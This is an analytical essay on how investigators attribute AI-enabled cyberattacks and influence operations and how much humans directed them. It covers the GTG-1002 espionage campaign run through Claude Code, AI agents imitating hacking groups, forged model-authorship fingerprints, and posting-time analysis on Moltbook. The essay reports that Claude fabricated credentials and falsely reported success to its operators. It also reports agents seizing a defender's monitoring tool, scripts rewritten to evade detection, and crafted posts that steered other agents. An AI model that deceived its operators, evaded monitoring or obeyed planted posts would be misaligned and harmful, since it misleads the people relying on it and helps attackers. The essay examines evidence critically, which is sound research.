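Some evidence is hard to remove because the operation depends on it. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) at University College Cork used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to write a script that finds a folder, compresses it and sends it to a server. They then had Cursor write a rule that detected the script, a new version of the script that escaped the rule, and a new rule for that version. They repeated this until they had seven versions, giving all their instructions in plain language.

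Each new version escaped all the existing rules. But when the researchers ran the scripts and recorded their behaviour, all seven opened the folder, compressed it and made a network connection. The detection rules were narrow, and Roedig and colleagues acknowledge that a human analyst would probably have written more general ones. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how easily new versions escape detection, but it shows why behaviour is harder to hide than structure, since anyone who wants to steal files over a network has to read them and send them somewhere.

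This also makes the behaviour poor evidence of AI use or human direction. A script by a human programmer would do the same three things, and so would an ordinary backup program, so the likelihood ratio between AI and human authorship is close to 1. Comments and variable names are more informative about authorship because the program's behaviour doesn't depend on them, but for the same reason an operator can easily change them.

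There are usually several ways to move through a network, so an attacker's choice of methods can help to identify a group. Changing methods takes more effort than deleting code comments, but less than changing some other signs.

### Five hacking groups played by one model

Security analysts identify hacking groups partly by their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK lists for each known group. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled and patient attacker, often backed by a state. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate five such groups. The paper's subtitle refers to "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", where attribution means identifying the group behind an attack.

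The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions based on one group's page in the catalogue. It worked in one of two cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practising attacks and defence. One range imitated a company, and the other imitated a pair of organisations in a military intelligence exercise. An AI defender, either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model called alias2-mini, had a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours. There were 20 runs, one for each combination of five groups, two ranges and two defenders.

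The attackers broke into the company network in all 10 runs there, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. All 10 runs in the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, mainly because barriers between parts of the network contained the attackers. Only the company runs therefore went far enough to give a useful comparison with the real groups:

| Group that Claude played | Country | Techniques observed | Techniques also in the group's profile |
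|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 38 | 21 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But the percentages measure only how much of an agent's behavior also appears in the profile of the group it was imitating. Many groups scan networks and guess passwords, so an agent with no assigned identity might score nearly as well. Because all 20 runs assigned an identity, it is impossible to tell how much the instructions contributed. The agents also used only 4–34% of the relevant techniques in the profiles, and none tried to destroy forensic evidence, although several of the real groups do.

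The paper treats a few methods from later in the attacks as signs of a particular group, but its own tables weaken this claim. It associates APT28 with pass-the-hash, logging in with a stored, scrambled form of a password, but Claude also did this when playing APT41, APT44 and Lazarus. DCSync, a way of getting passwords from a network's central server, supposedly distinguished APT29 but also appeared in a run as APT44. Capturing passwords through the Linux login system supposedly distinguished APT41 but also appeared in a run as APT28.

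Every run began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In 8 of the 10 company runs, the attacker also took over Velociraptor, the defender's monitoring tool, which was in none of the profiles. The paper describes the agents' behaviour as "too generic" to distinguish one group from another. This is a problem for attribution, but it also undermines the paper's warning about false flags, because an agent that behaves much the same whichever group it imitates is unlikely to frame a particular one convincingly.

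The results support a narrower claim than the one in the subtitle, which is that if several groups used the same agent, their early methods might become too similar to tell apart. The study didn't ask human analysts to name the groups, and real investigators can also consider an attacker's servers, malware and choice of victims. The study used only one attacking model, and all 20 runs used the same agent framework, made by the company where several of the researchers work. A preliminary test with another framework gave similar matches for APT28 and APT29.

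The common behaviour might instead help to identify the agent. But human intruders also scan networks and guess passwords, and the agents could take over Velociraptor only because the range contained working login details for it. Testing this would require putting human attackers and other models in the same network.

### Making one model look like another

Imitating another model's writing has worked better. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same documents. Classifiers identified the right model for 85.9% of the unaltered summaries. The researchers then trained a small model, without access to those classifiers, to rewrite a summary to resemble a chosen model's work.

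On average, the classifiers misidentified the source as the chosen model 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method. Hiding the source was easier than imitating a chosen model. The classifiers failed to identify the true model for 61% to 86% of the summaries, depending on the rewriting method. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, ranging from 5% for scientific papers to 70% for news.

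A model label can therefore lose most of its value as evidence. If the classifiers' errors on unaltered summaries are spread evenly over the three wrong models, each wrong label appears about 5% of the time. A label is then about 18 times as likely when the named model wrote the summary as when a particular other model did. The ratio falls to about 1.4 when the alternative is that someone rewrote the summary to get that label.

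The attack is less reliable when the forger doesn't know which models the classifier can choose from. Adding the open model Gemma to the list reduced success on news summaries from 70% to 41%, and adding Qwen reduced it to 48%. But after Yuan and colleagues trained their rewriter further on Gemma's summaries, it could make those summaries pass as a chosen commercial model's work 68% of the time. An operator could use the attack to make investigators ask the wrong company for records, or to embarrass that company.

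### Posing as an AI and posing as a person

False flags can also mislead investigators about how much a human directed an operation. A person can pose as an autonomous AI, or an operator can make an AI look like a person.

Someone who directed an attack may want to blame a malfunctioning agent, especially since legal responsibility can depend on how closely a person controlled it. Someone else may want attention for an apparently independent machine, or to damage the reputation of the model's developer. Faking autonomy takes little skill because a model can write everything. A detector would correctly label the text as AI-written, which an investigator might wrongly take as evidence that the agent acted on its own. An ordinary scheduling program can add activity through the night. The person's prompts would expose the deception, but they may exist only on the person's computer or in provider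 records.

Making an AI look human benefits people who run fake journalist personas, romance scams or large numbers of social media accounts, because these depend on the audience believing they are dealing with a real person. It can also help an attacker avoid a provider's attention. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) points out that forensic experts have long dealt with people who disguise their writing, but that imitating someone else's style used to require a human. Cheap chatbots and personal writing available online have together changed this.

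Models don't yet imitate human writing well without help. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models tried to imitate the writing of ordinary people, and GPTZero labelled fewer than 55% of the results as human in every test, and often fewer than 20%. For GPT-4o, the share was close to zero. An operator can improve on this by using a humanizer, a tool that rewrites text to seem human-written, or by telling an agent to avoid stock phrases and to be active only during office hours.

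The possibility of forgery limits how strong any easily planted sign can be. Let *s* be the share of genuine cases that show the sign, *q* the share of other cases that show it by accident, and *f* the share of other cases in which someone plants it. If planting and accident are independent, the likelihood ratio is

s / (q + f − qf)

Suppose *s* is 90% and *q* is 0.1%. If nobody plants the sign, the ratio is 900. If people plant it in 2% of the other cases, the ratio falls to about 43. Eliminating accidental errors would raise it only to 45, so a better classifier would hardly help. An investigator would learn more by finding out who had a reason to plant the sign.

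### How many operators take the trouble

Evasion takes effort, and many operators may not bother with it. The "deepseek_" file names and CopyCop's leftover prompts are evidence for this. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found plenty of AI text with an ordinary detector, so many people who don't disclose their AI use evidently don't hide it well either. Roedig and colleagues observe that attackers work under time pressure and often lack skilled programmers.

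These examples can't show how common carelessness is, because investigators are more likely to notice careless operators. Evasion is also getting easier. A short instruction was enough to get Cursor to produce a script that escaped a detection rule, and anyone can buy a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to look human-written.

A detector can still be useful when a sizeable minority evade it. Suppose that 30% of the operators who use AI text run it through a humanizer, and that a detector catches 95% of unaltered AI text and 4% of humanized text. It would catch about 68% of the AI text overall. If it almost never flags human text, a flag remains strong evidence of AI use. If an operator was equally likely to have used AI or not before the test, the probability that they used it would be 24% after no flag, compared with 5% if nobody used a humanizer.

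The share of operators who hide their use of AI probably differs a lot between beginners and experienced groups, so no single figure would suit every case.

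## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

An operator can mislead outside investigators by rewriting AI text or renaming variables, but the company that runs the model may still have the original prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) drew on such records to describe hackers who used Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for groups that misuse AI.

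Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

People chose each target and entered it into a framework they had built around Claude Code. The framework connected Claude to ordinary security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. It divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several Claude agents and based its next requests on the results. The agents mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported what they had found. A person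 then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network and made the final decision about which data to take.

People therefore set the goal and approved the most important actions, while Claude chose many of the smaller steps. It is much less clear how thoroughly people checked the results.

### Evidence of a Chinese sponsor

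Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its November report didn't set out the evidence. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, described some of it to Congress in December, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He cited the network the group used to hide its location, its targets and its working hours. The operators followed the Chinese workday, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

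None of this evidence comes from Claude's style or mistakes. The working hours also suggest that people had to be present for at least part of the work, because an agent wouldn't need to stop at midday. How large a part depends on what stopped. If people stopped typing but the agents kept sending requests, the pattern fits long unattended runs. If all the requests stopped, the agents probably couldn't get far without a person, or the operators didn't want to leave them running. Graham attributed the pattern to "the operators" without specifying which of these happened.

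Later descriptions of the sponsor are more cautious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", and the MITRE catalogue describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the "total effort". In a shorter summary on its website, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. It based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns in its own records, but did not publish the underlying counts or a formula.

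The most striking evidence was the speed. The website summary originally gave a peak of thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Technology Magazine (2026) still repeated the original figure in January.

Even the corrected rate is strong evidence that nobody approved the requests one by one, because a person can't read and judge several requests a second. It is much weaker evidence about who chose the steps, since a single prompt can set off more than a hundred actions whether it contains a detailed plan or only a general aim. If "autonomous" includes choosing the steps, Anthropic went too far in writing that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model".

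Anthropic also noted that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as text, and inferred that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for a person to review. But someone who asks for a short summary of a large file creates the same imbalance.

The percentage could be a share of several different things. Anthropic published two worked examples, one of an attack on a newly found weakness and one of copying a database. Each lists what Claude did, what the operator did and roughly how long both took. These examples, together with other published details, give different answers depending on what is counted:

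| What is counted | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and decisions, assuming 1,000 requests in a campaign | 1,000 | 6 | 99% |
| Time spent on the attack | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Time spent on the database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Steps listed for the attack | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Steps listed for the database | 9 | 2 | 82% |

Only the counts of steps fall entirely within Anthropic's range. That may be a coincidence, but Graham's written testimony also described the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks, with people reviewing Claude's output and directing it in the remaining 10 to 20%. If the four to six decision points were the only human tasks, a campaign would have had between 20 and 60 tasks.

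Claude's share of the tasks depends on how the attack is divided into tasks. For example, one of the nine database steps was to map the database's structure and query its tables of user accounts. Counting these as two steps would raise Claude's share from 82% to 83%. A simple count also gives the decision to break into a government agency the same weight as a network scan.

In his spoken testimony, Graham instead described the figure as the share of work "that previously required humans to do". This compares the campaign with an imaginary one run entirely by people. The two measures can differ a lot, because an agent may catalogue hundreds of services on a network that a human team would not bother to list. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. If everyone's work counted equally, Claude's share would be ten elevenths,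 or 91%.

The figure also covers only "tactical" work, which excludes strategic work such as choosing targets, and probably building the framework. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) kept this qualification in a letter to Anthropic, writing of the "tactical workload", but Anthropic's website summary gave the figure as a share of "the campaign". Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so it could not directly measure work that people did elsewhere.

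### Credentials that did not work

Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" when reporting to its operators. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. Anthropic didn't publish examples or say how often each kind of error occurred.

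Some of the errors are easier to catch than others. A failed login exposes a made-up password, and software can test the login automatically. When Claude presents public information as secret, the information itself may be accurate, so recognising the mistake takes a web search or some knowledge of the subject.

The errors may show that people were little involved. An operator who gave each command and read each answer would soon have noticed that a password didn't work, whereas an unattended agent could carry on for hours as though it did. But false credentials could also be a sign of human work, since Anthropic wrote that the errors required careful validation of "all claimed results", and Graham testified that this took up more of the operators' time.

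The errors can't show whether people supervised Claude closely or not at all, because they occur before anyone can check the output. When Claude invents a password, it does so while writing its answer, whether or not a person is waiting to read it. The errors are about as likely under close supervision as under none, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. Long unattended runs might produce more errors than closely guided ones, but nobody has published the error rates needed to test this.

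An invented case in a court filing is different because it has survived whatever checks took place. A provider's records also contain errors that someone caught a minute later. To learn about checking, an investigator has to look at what happened after the error:

| What follows the false credential in the records | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Claude tries it, the login fails, and another request follows within seconds | Software caught the error without a person |
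| After a pause, someone types a question about that credential | A person read the result and doubted it |
| Someone approves the next stage seconds after receiving a long report | The person didn't read the report closely |
| Claude copies it into the final files without testing it | Nobody caught the error within Claude, though someone may have tested the credential elsewhere |

The most useful entry would be a typed message questioning a specific false result. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described something close to this to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Technology Magazine, Klein said that people were involved only at "a few critical chokepoints" and gave examples of what they told Claude. Most amounted to yes, no or thank you, but one was "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" If Klein was paraphrasing a real message, somebody had read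 at least one result critically. Anthropic would still have to rule out the possibility that the framework sent the message automatically.

Some of an operator's checks on Claude's work would not appear in Anthropic's records. If an operator copied a password from Claude's report and tried it by hand, the failed login might appear only in the victim's records. An investigator would need both sets of records to see the whole sequence.

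The published timings also leave little time for careful checking. In the worked examples, a person spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude hours. That is enough time to read a summary and try a few passwords, but hardly enough to validate every result. Perhaps the operators checked less than Anthropic's wording suggests, or software did some of the checking. They may also have checked results outside Claude, in which case the estimate could understate their share of the effort. For example, if Claude worked for four hours and the operator reviewed the results for ten minutes, the operator's share of the time would be 4%. Another hour of testing passwords on a separate computer would raise it to 23%.

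### The "hybrid model" reading

Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it "a hybrid model" in which the AI coordinated and carried out technical tasks while people supervised the critical decisions. She doubted the 90% figure, partly because people would have had to correct invented credentials by hand. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, considered the attacks trivial but thought it important that the AI had largely coordinated them.

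Much of this disagreement is about what to call the operation. Anthropic also described human supervision, and Graham told Congress that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points". The think tank IAPS called the agent "semi-autonomous" in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. The House Committee on Homeland Security used "Partially Autonomous" in the headline of its press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

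Mitrokotsa raised a more substantial objection, that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. An ordinary script can run scanners and try stolen passwords on hundreds of machines without a person approving each attempt, so speed alone can't show that Claude was making decisions. Better evidence would be a transcript in which Claude found something unexpected and chose a next step that neither the operator nor the framework had specified. Anthropic described decisions of this kind, such as judging which stolen data had intelligence value, but didn't publish the transcripts.

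### Missing indicators and the company's interest

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that other organisations can search for in their own records, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers. Anthropic's report had none. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether the same campaign had targeted them. Murray also suggested that Claude's false reports of success might explain why so few of the attacks worked.

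Harsher criticism appeared in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), where security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Security expert Kevin Beaumont took the lack of indicators as a sign that Anthropic didn't want anyone to challenge its claims. Anthropic didn't answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. Graham later testified that the company had shared indicators with partners, including other AI developers, which may have helped them defend themselves but didn't let the public check the report.

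Publishing the indicators would have let victims confirm the intrusions and might have helped researchers link the servers to a known Chinese group. But it would have revealed little about the 80 to 90% estimate, because the hackers relied mainly on open-source tools that human intruders also use.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) catalogued the techniques of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several actors that Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attributed to the way the operation's framework let Claude link techniques together and act on the results. The score isn't independent evidence of autonomy, since Anthropic designed it and applied it using its own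 records. But the comparison shows that an analyst with only a list of techniques could easily have missed what was unusual about the campaign.

Anthropic also had reasons to promote the story. It sells Claude to businesses, and its report encouraged security teams to use AI for defence. Graham used the case in Congress to argue for government testing of models and for restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. But the report was also embarrassing, because it disclosed that hackers had used Claude to break into other organisations and that Claude had repeatedly given them false information. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to ask for the underlying records, but they don't show that any particular claim is false.

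Anthropic could see the prompts, Claude's answers, the time of each request and connections between accounts. A victim would have seen scans and logins, with little evidence of whether Claude or a person had chosen them. Anthropic's account of whether people approved individual actions therefore deserves considerable weight. Its percentage for Claude's share of the work deserves less, because the records don't cover work outside Claude and it is unclear how Anthropic calculated the figure.

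Other official publications don't add independent support. MITRE lists more than 20 techniques for the campaign but cites the same source for all of them, and its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. The congressional letter also attributes the estimate to Anthropic's analysis.

Outsiders sometimes find better evidence. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), researchers at the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong in June 2026 that contained victims' source code, attack scripts and operator logs. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek against government bodies and financial companies, for tasks such as reworking exploits and creating phishing pages. If such logs preserve the operators' instructions, outsiders don't have to rely on the provider's account to study how much humans directed the operation.

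Anthropic published more evidence in its September 2026 report, which included indicators of compromise for several other campaigns. Security experts largely welcomed it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic also described operations with varying autonomy, from people asking Claude for help with code to groups of agents attacking several victims for hours or days with little supervision. Even in the more autonomous operations, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results. Several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step, so the damage an attack causes is a poor guide to how autonomous it was.

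The amount of human direction could also vary widely within one operation. Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group whose 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule, unsupervised. The group's operators were directly involved in breaking into networks. A single percentage for the whole group would have hidden this difference.

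## Posting times on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Anthropic could time every request that the hackers sent to Claude. Outsiders rarely have such records, but anyone can see when an agent posts on a public website. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) used posting times to estimate how many accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, acted on their own and how many had people prompting them.

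Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post, while people watch. Within days, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and proposing a private language. One person's agent created a religion called "crustafarianism" and built a website for it, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Some widely shared claims on X about the site were fabricated, but many strange posts did appear on Moltbook, and it was unclear who had prompted them.

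### Agents that wake on a schedule

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs periodic "heartbeat" tasks and scheduled jobs. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a heartbeat comes about every 30 minutes, and OpenClaw also prompts the model whenever a message arrives.

Moltbook's instructions told agents to add the site to their heartbeat. The version that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on 30 January told agents that hadn't checked Moltbook for at least four hours to fetch a page of instructions from the site and follow it. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Zenity Labs' study of the site some weeks later, reports a default of 30 minutes. The page it describes suggested looking at the feed every few hours and posting "when you have something to share", and called this rhythm a reminder, not a strict rule. The heartbeat therefore determines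 when an agent wakes up, but not whether it posts.

### Why the wording could not settle the question

A model can write the same post whether or not a person has just asked for it, and an owner can tell an OpenClaw agent exactly what to publish. People could also post without an agent. Li writes that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent, and that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The security company 10a Labs notes in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that a person could pass the site's test for agents by hand or with a language model.

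Posts about an agent's inner life are especially hard to interpret. As Lewis (2026) points out in *Autoreflection*, OpenClaw's standard personality file includes the line "You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions included a suggestion to share something the agent had done for "your human". A post about becoming a self could therefore come from a prompt its owner sent a minute earlier, a template the owner never edited, or other agents' posts.

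In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged some agents' complaints about spam to be real because they were so vague, and suspected human involvement in a more targeted one. He almost believed an agent that described spending weeks debating software designs, which no agent on the site could have done. That confabulation is good evidence that a model wrote the post, but it doesn't indicate whether a person prompted it.

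### Measuring irregularity

Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever it suits them. The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the intervals are:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. If an agent's posts are 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes apart, the mean is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. For gaps of 2, 3, 240 and 5 minutes, the mean is 62.5 and the standard deviation is about 102.5, so the coefficient is about 1.64. Dividing by the mean makes an agent that posts every half-hour comparable with one that posts every six hours.

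Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and treated the rest as mixed. The paper's second version, dated 12 February, gives very different results from the first:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 days | 14 days |
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Comments | 405,707 | 447,043 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
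| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced | 36.9% | 54.8% |

The percentages cover only the agents with enough posts to classify. In the second version, the 15.3% is about 1,500 agents, or 2.7% of all the agents in the data.

Li attributes the change to the longer period, which reveals more irregularity, and to measuring only the gaps between posts and ignoring comments. The results clearly depend heavily on such choices. They also describe only the site's first two weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), revised in October, analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

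The second version's new results also weaken an argument for the method. They show no significant association between timing and either ownership or content. The discussion still reports that irregular accounts more often had owners with throwaway Twitter accounts and posted more promotional material, and Li argues that this relationship should not appear if the timing measure captured only random variation. Li now takes the lack of association to mean that timing and content reflect different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, but by Li's own argument, random variation would produce the same result.

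### Tracing six famous themes

Li searched for keywords related to six themes that had attracted attention, found the earliest post or comment on each, and looked up the timing of the account behind it:

| Theme | Timing of the earliest account | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | Probably started by a person |
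| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | Probably started by a person, because it declined after a shutdown |
| "My human" | Too few posts to classify | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
| A secret language | Too few posts to classify | Unclear |

The paper's abstract attributes four of the six themes to accounts with irregular timing, but the table lists only three such themes. Li counted hostility to humans as the fourth because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.14% after the site shut down and restarted. The share for "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, but Li attributed that decline to a disruption of the platform's suggestions.

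Li emphasises that none of the themes came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence, because few accounts were clearly autonomous. Only four of the earliest accounts had enough posts to classify. Four classified accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous account and a 39% chance of including at least three human-influenced ones.

The earliest match may not have started the trend either, since the keywords for consciousness included ordinary words such as "existence" and "awareness". The first match was a post about error correction in several fields, apparently by an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus published a 601-character comment that night 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have posted at least some of the account's comments, even though Li considered the account human-influenced.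 A person could still have told the agent to reply to people.

For Crustafarianism, Li also relied on the wording. The founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and Li considered this absurd precision typical of human writing, though a model could easily produce it. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the agent's owner said the religion had appeared "while I slept". The owner may have been exaggerating, or may have instructed the agent before going to bed. Irregular posting is compatible with any of these explanations.

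### The shutdown as a natural experiment

After researchers discovered the security flaw, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, according to Li. The site then reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that might affect autonomous and human-influenced agents differently. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were human-influenced, compared with 36.9% overall. Li considers this the main evidence that the timing method works.

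But the 36.9% comes from the first version of the paper. The figure in the second version is 54.8%, which makes human-influenced accounts 1.6 times as common among the early returners as among all classified accounts, not 2.4 times. If the 87.7% also comes from the first version, the experiment tests only the old classification.

A more basic problem is that every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so the test shows whose owners were paying attention. Attentive owners may prompt their agents more often, but they may simply want to get an unattended agent running again quickly.

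The shutdown could also have made regular agents look irregular. Suppose that over 14 days an agent has 73 gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours, caused by the shutdown. The mean gap is 4.54 hours and the standard deviation is 4.62, so the coefficient of variation is 1.02. Under Li's method, this agent would count as human-influenced even if nobody had ever prompted it to post. With only ten four-hour gaps and the same interruption, the coefficient would be 1.51. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Any account that posted before the shutdown and soon after it would have this long gap, which might explain much of the 87.7%.

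The dates of the outage are uncertain too. The paper says that the site was offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, about 68 hours. Yet Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, and Lewis quotes several posts from 1 and 2 February. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) found a 41.7-hour gap in its own Moltbook data, so a long interruption probably occurred. But an error in the restart time would change which accounts count as returning in the first six hours.

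### Regular posts that people planned

A low coefficient is good evidence that software controlled the timing, but a person may have decided everything else. Zenity Labs points out that an owner can dictate a post and have OpenClaw publish posts at regular intervals. Li's method would classify such an account as autonomous even if a person had written every word.

Zenity Labs ran a campaign of this kind to see whether it could steer other people's agents. Its researchers created several accounts and controlled them all through OpenClaw, instructing it, for example, which account should publish which post. Moltbook limited new accounts to one post every two hours and older ones to one every 30 minutes. An account that posted whenever the limit allowed would have a coefficient close to zero.

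The researchers tested their wording by showing agents a copy of Moltbook's feed in which they had replaced one post with their own. They recorded whether the agents ignored the post, voted for it, commented or opened its link. The agents mostly ignored crude commands but responded well to stories that ended with an open question. The researchers then used software to generate varied posts from templates, and voted for the posts from their own accounts. People had set the goal and designed the messages, and software worded and scheduled the individual posts.

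In less than a week, more than 1,000 internet addresses opened the link. Zenity Labs took each address to be an agent following the campaign's instructions. If so, these agents were doing what a stranger wanted, perhaps without their owners knowing. An agent could do this during an ordinary heartbeat, so its timing would stay regular. Li's categories don't distinguish such an agent from one that chose its own action.

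Li's analysis of four extremely active accounts also shows that mechanical timing can be a sign of human planning. Together, the accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the first ten days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li inferred that one person was running all four with a script. 10a Labs similarly found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Looking for coordination between accounts is a more convincing use of timing because independent agents are unlikely to appear coordinated by chance. It still doesn't show whether the operator wrote the comments or had a model write them.

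### Irregular posts from unattended agents

An agent can also post irregularly without human prompting. Lewis lists several reasons: someone mentions the agent, the site or model provider limits its requests, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner uses up the model usage they paid for. An agent may also check the site on schedule and decide not to post.

The last possibility alone can hide a perfectly regular heartbeat. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook every four hours and has the same probability *p* of posting each time, independent of its earlier decisions. Over a long period, its coefficient of variation will be

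√(1 − *p*)

If an agent posts after a quarter of its checks, the coefficient is about 0.87, which Li classes as mixed. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts after more than three-quarters of its checks. Randomness in whether the agent posts after a check can't by itself push the long-run coefficient above 1.0, but bursts of activity or long interruptions can.

Other studies suggest that bursts are common on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, with a coefficient of at least 0.7. Many typically waited less than a minute between actions, which the study took as a clear sign of automation. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents in its data were all more active at some times of day than others, and that several concentrated their activity in periods of two to six hours.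 Both studies included comments, so they don't directly test Li's measure, but they show that automated accounts can be very irregular.

Agents also react to one another. *Fast Response or Silence* reports that half of the replies arrived within about 4.6 seconds. Li left out comments partly because reactive agents would look irregular "regardless of autonomy". The same problem can affect posts if an event prompts an agent to start a new discussion.

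Lewis is right that regular timing can be decisive evidence of automation, whereas irregular timing is only suggestive, but goes too far in treating very fast comments as proof that nobody was using an agent as a puppet. The agent eudaemon_0 once published two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second, so a person can't have typed and posted them one after the other. But the agent also campaigned for private messaging between agents, and Astral Codex Ten reports that its owner created the messaging app it preferred. The owner may have set that goal without approving any of the agent's comments. Even a much longer record, such as the 59 hours of activity by an agent that attacked a software maintainer's reputation, isn't enough to establish how much a human directed the agent without evidence about its instructions.

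Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be prompted or autonomous, and suggests controlled experiments to provide them. Researchers already run their own agents on Moltbook. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave one type of agent "FULL autonomy" to choose its topics and told it not to wait for human input. An experiment could compare agents given these instructions with agents that people prompt by hand and agents that publish dictated posts on a schedule. Because the researchers would know how much they had directed each agent, they could count how often the coefficient of variation led to the wrong classification.

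## The AI agent that attacked a software maintainer's reputation

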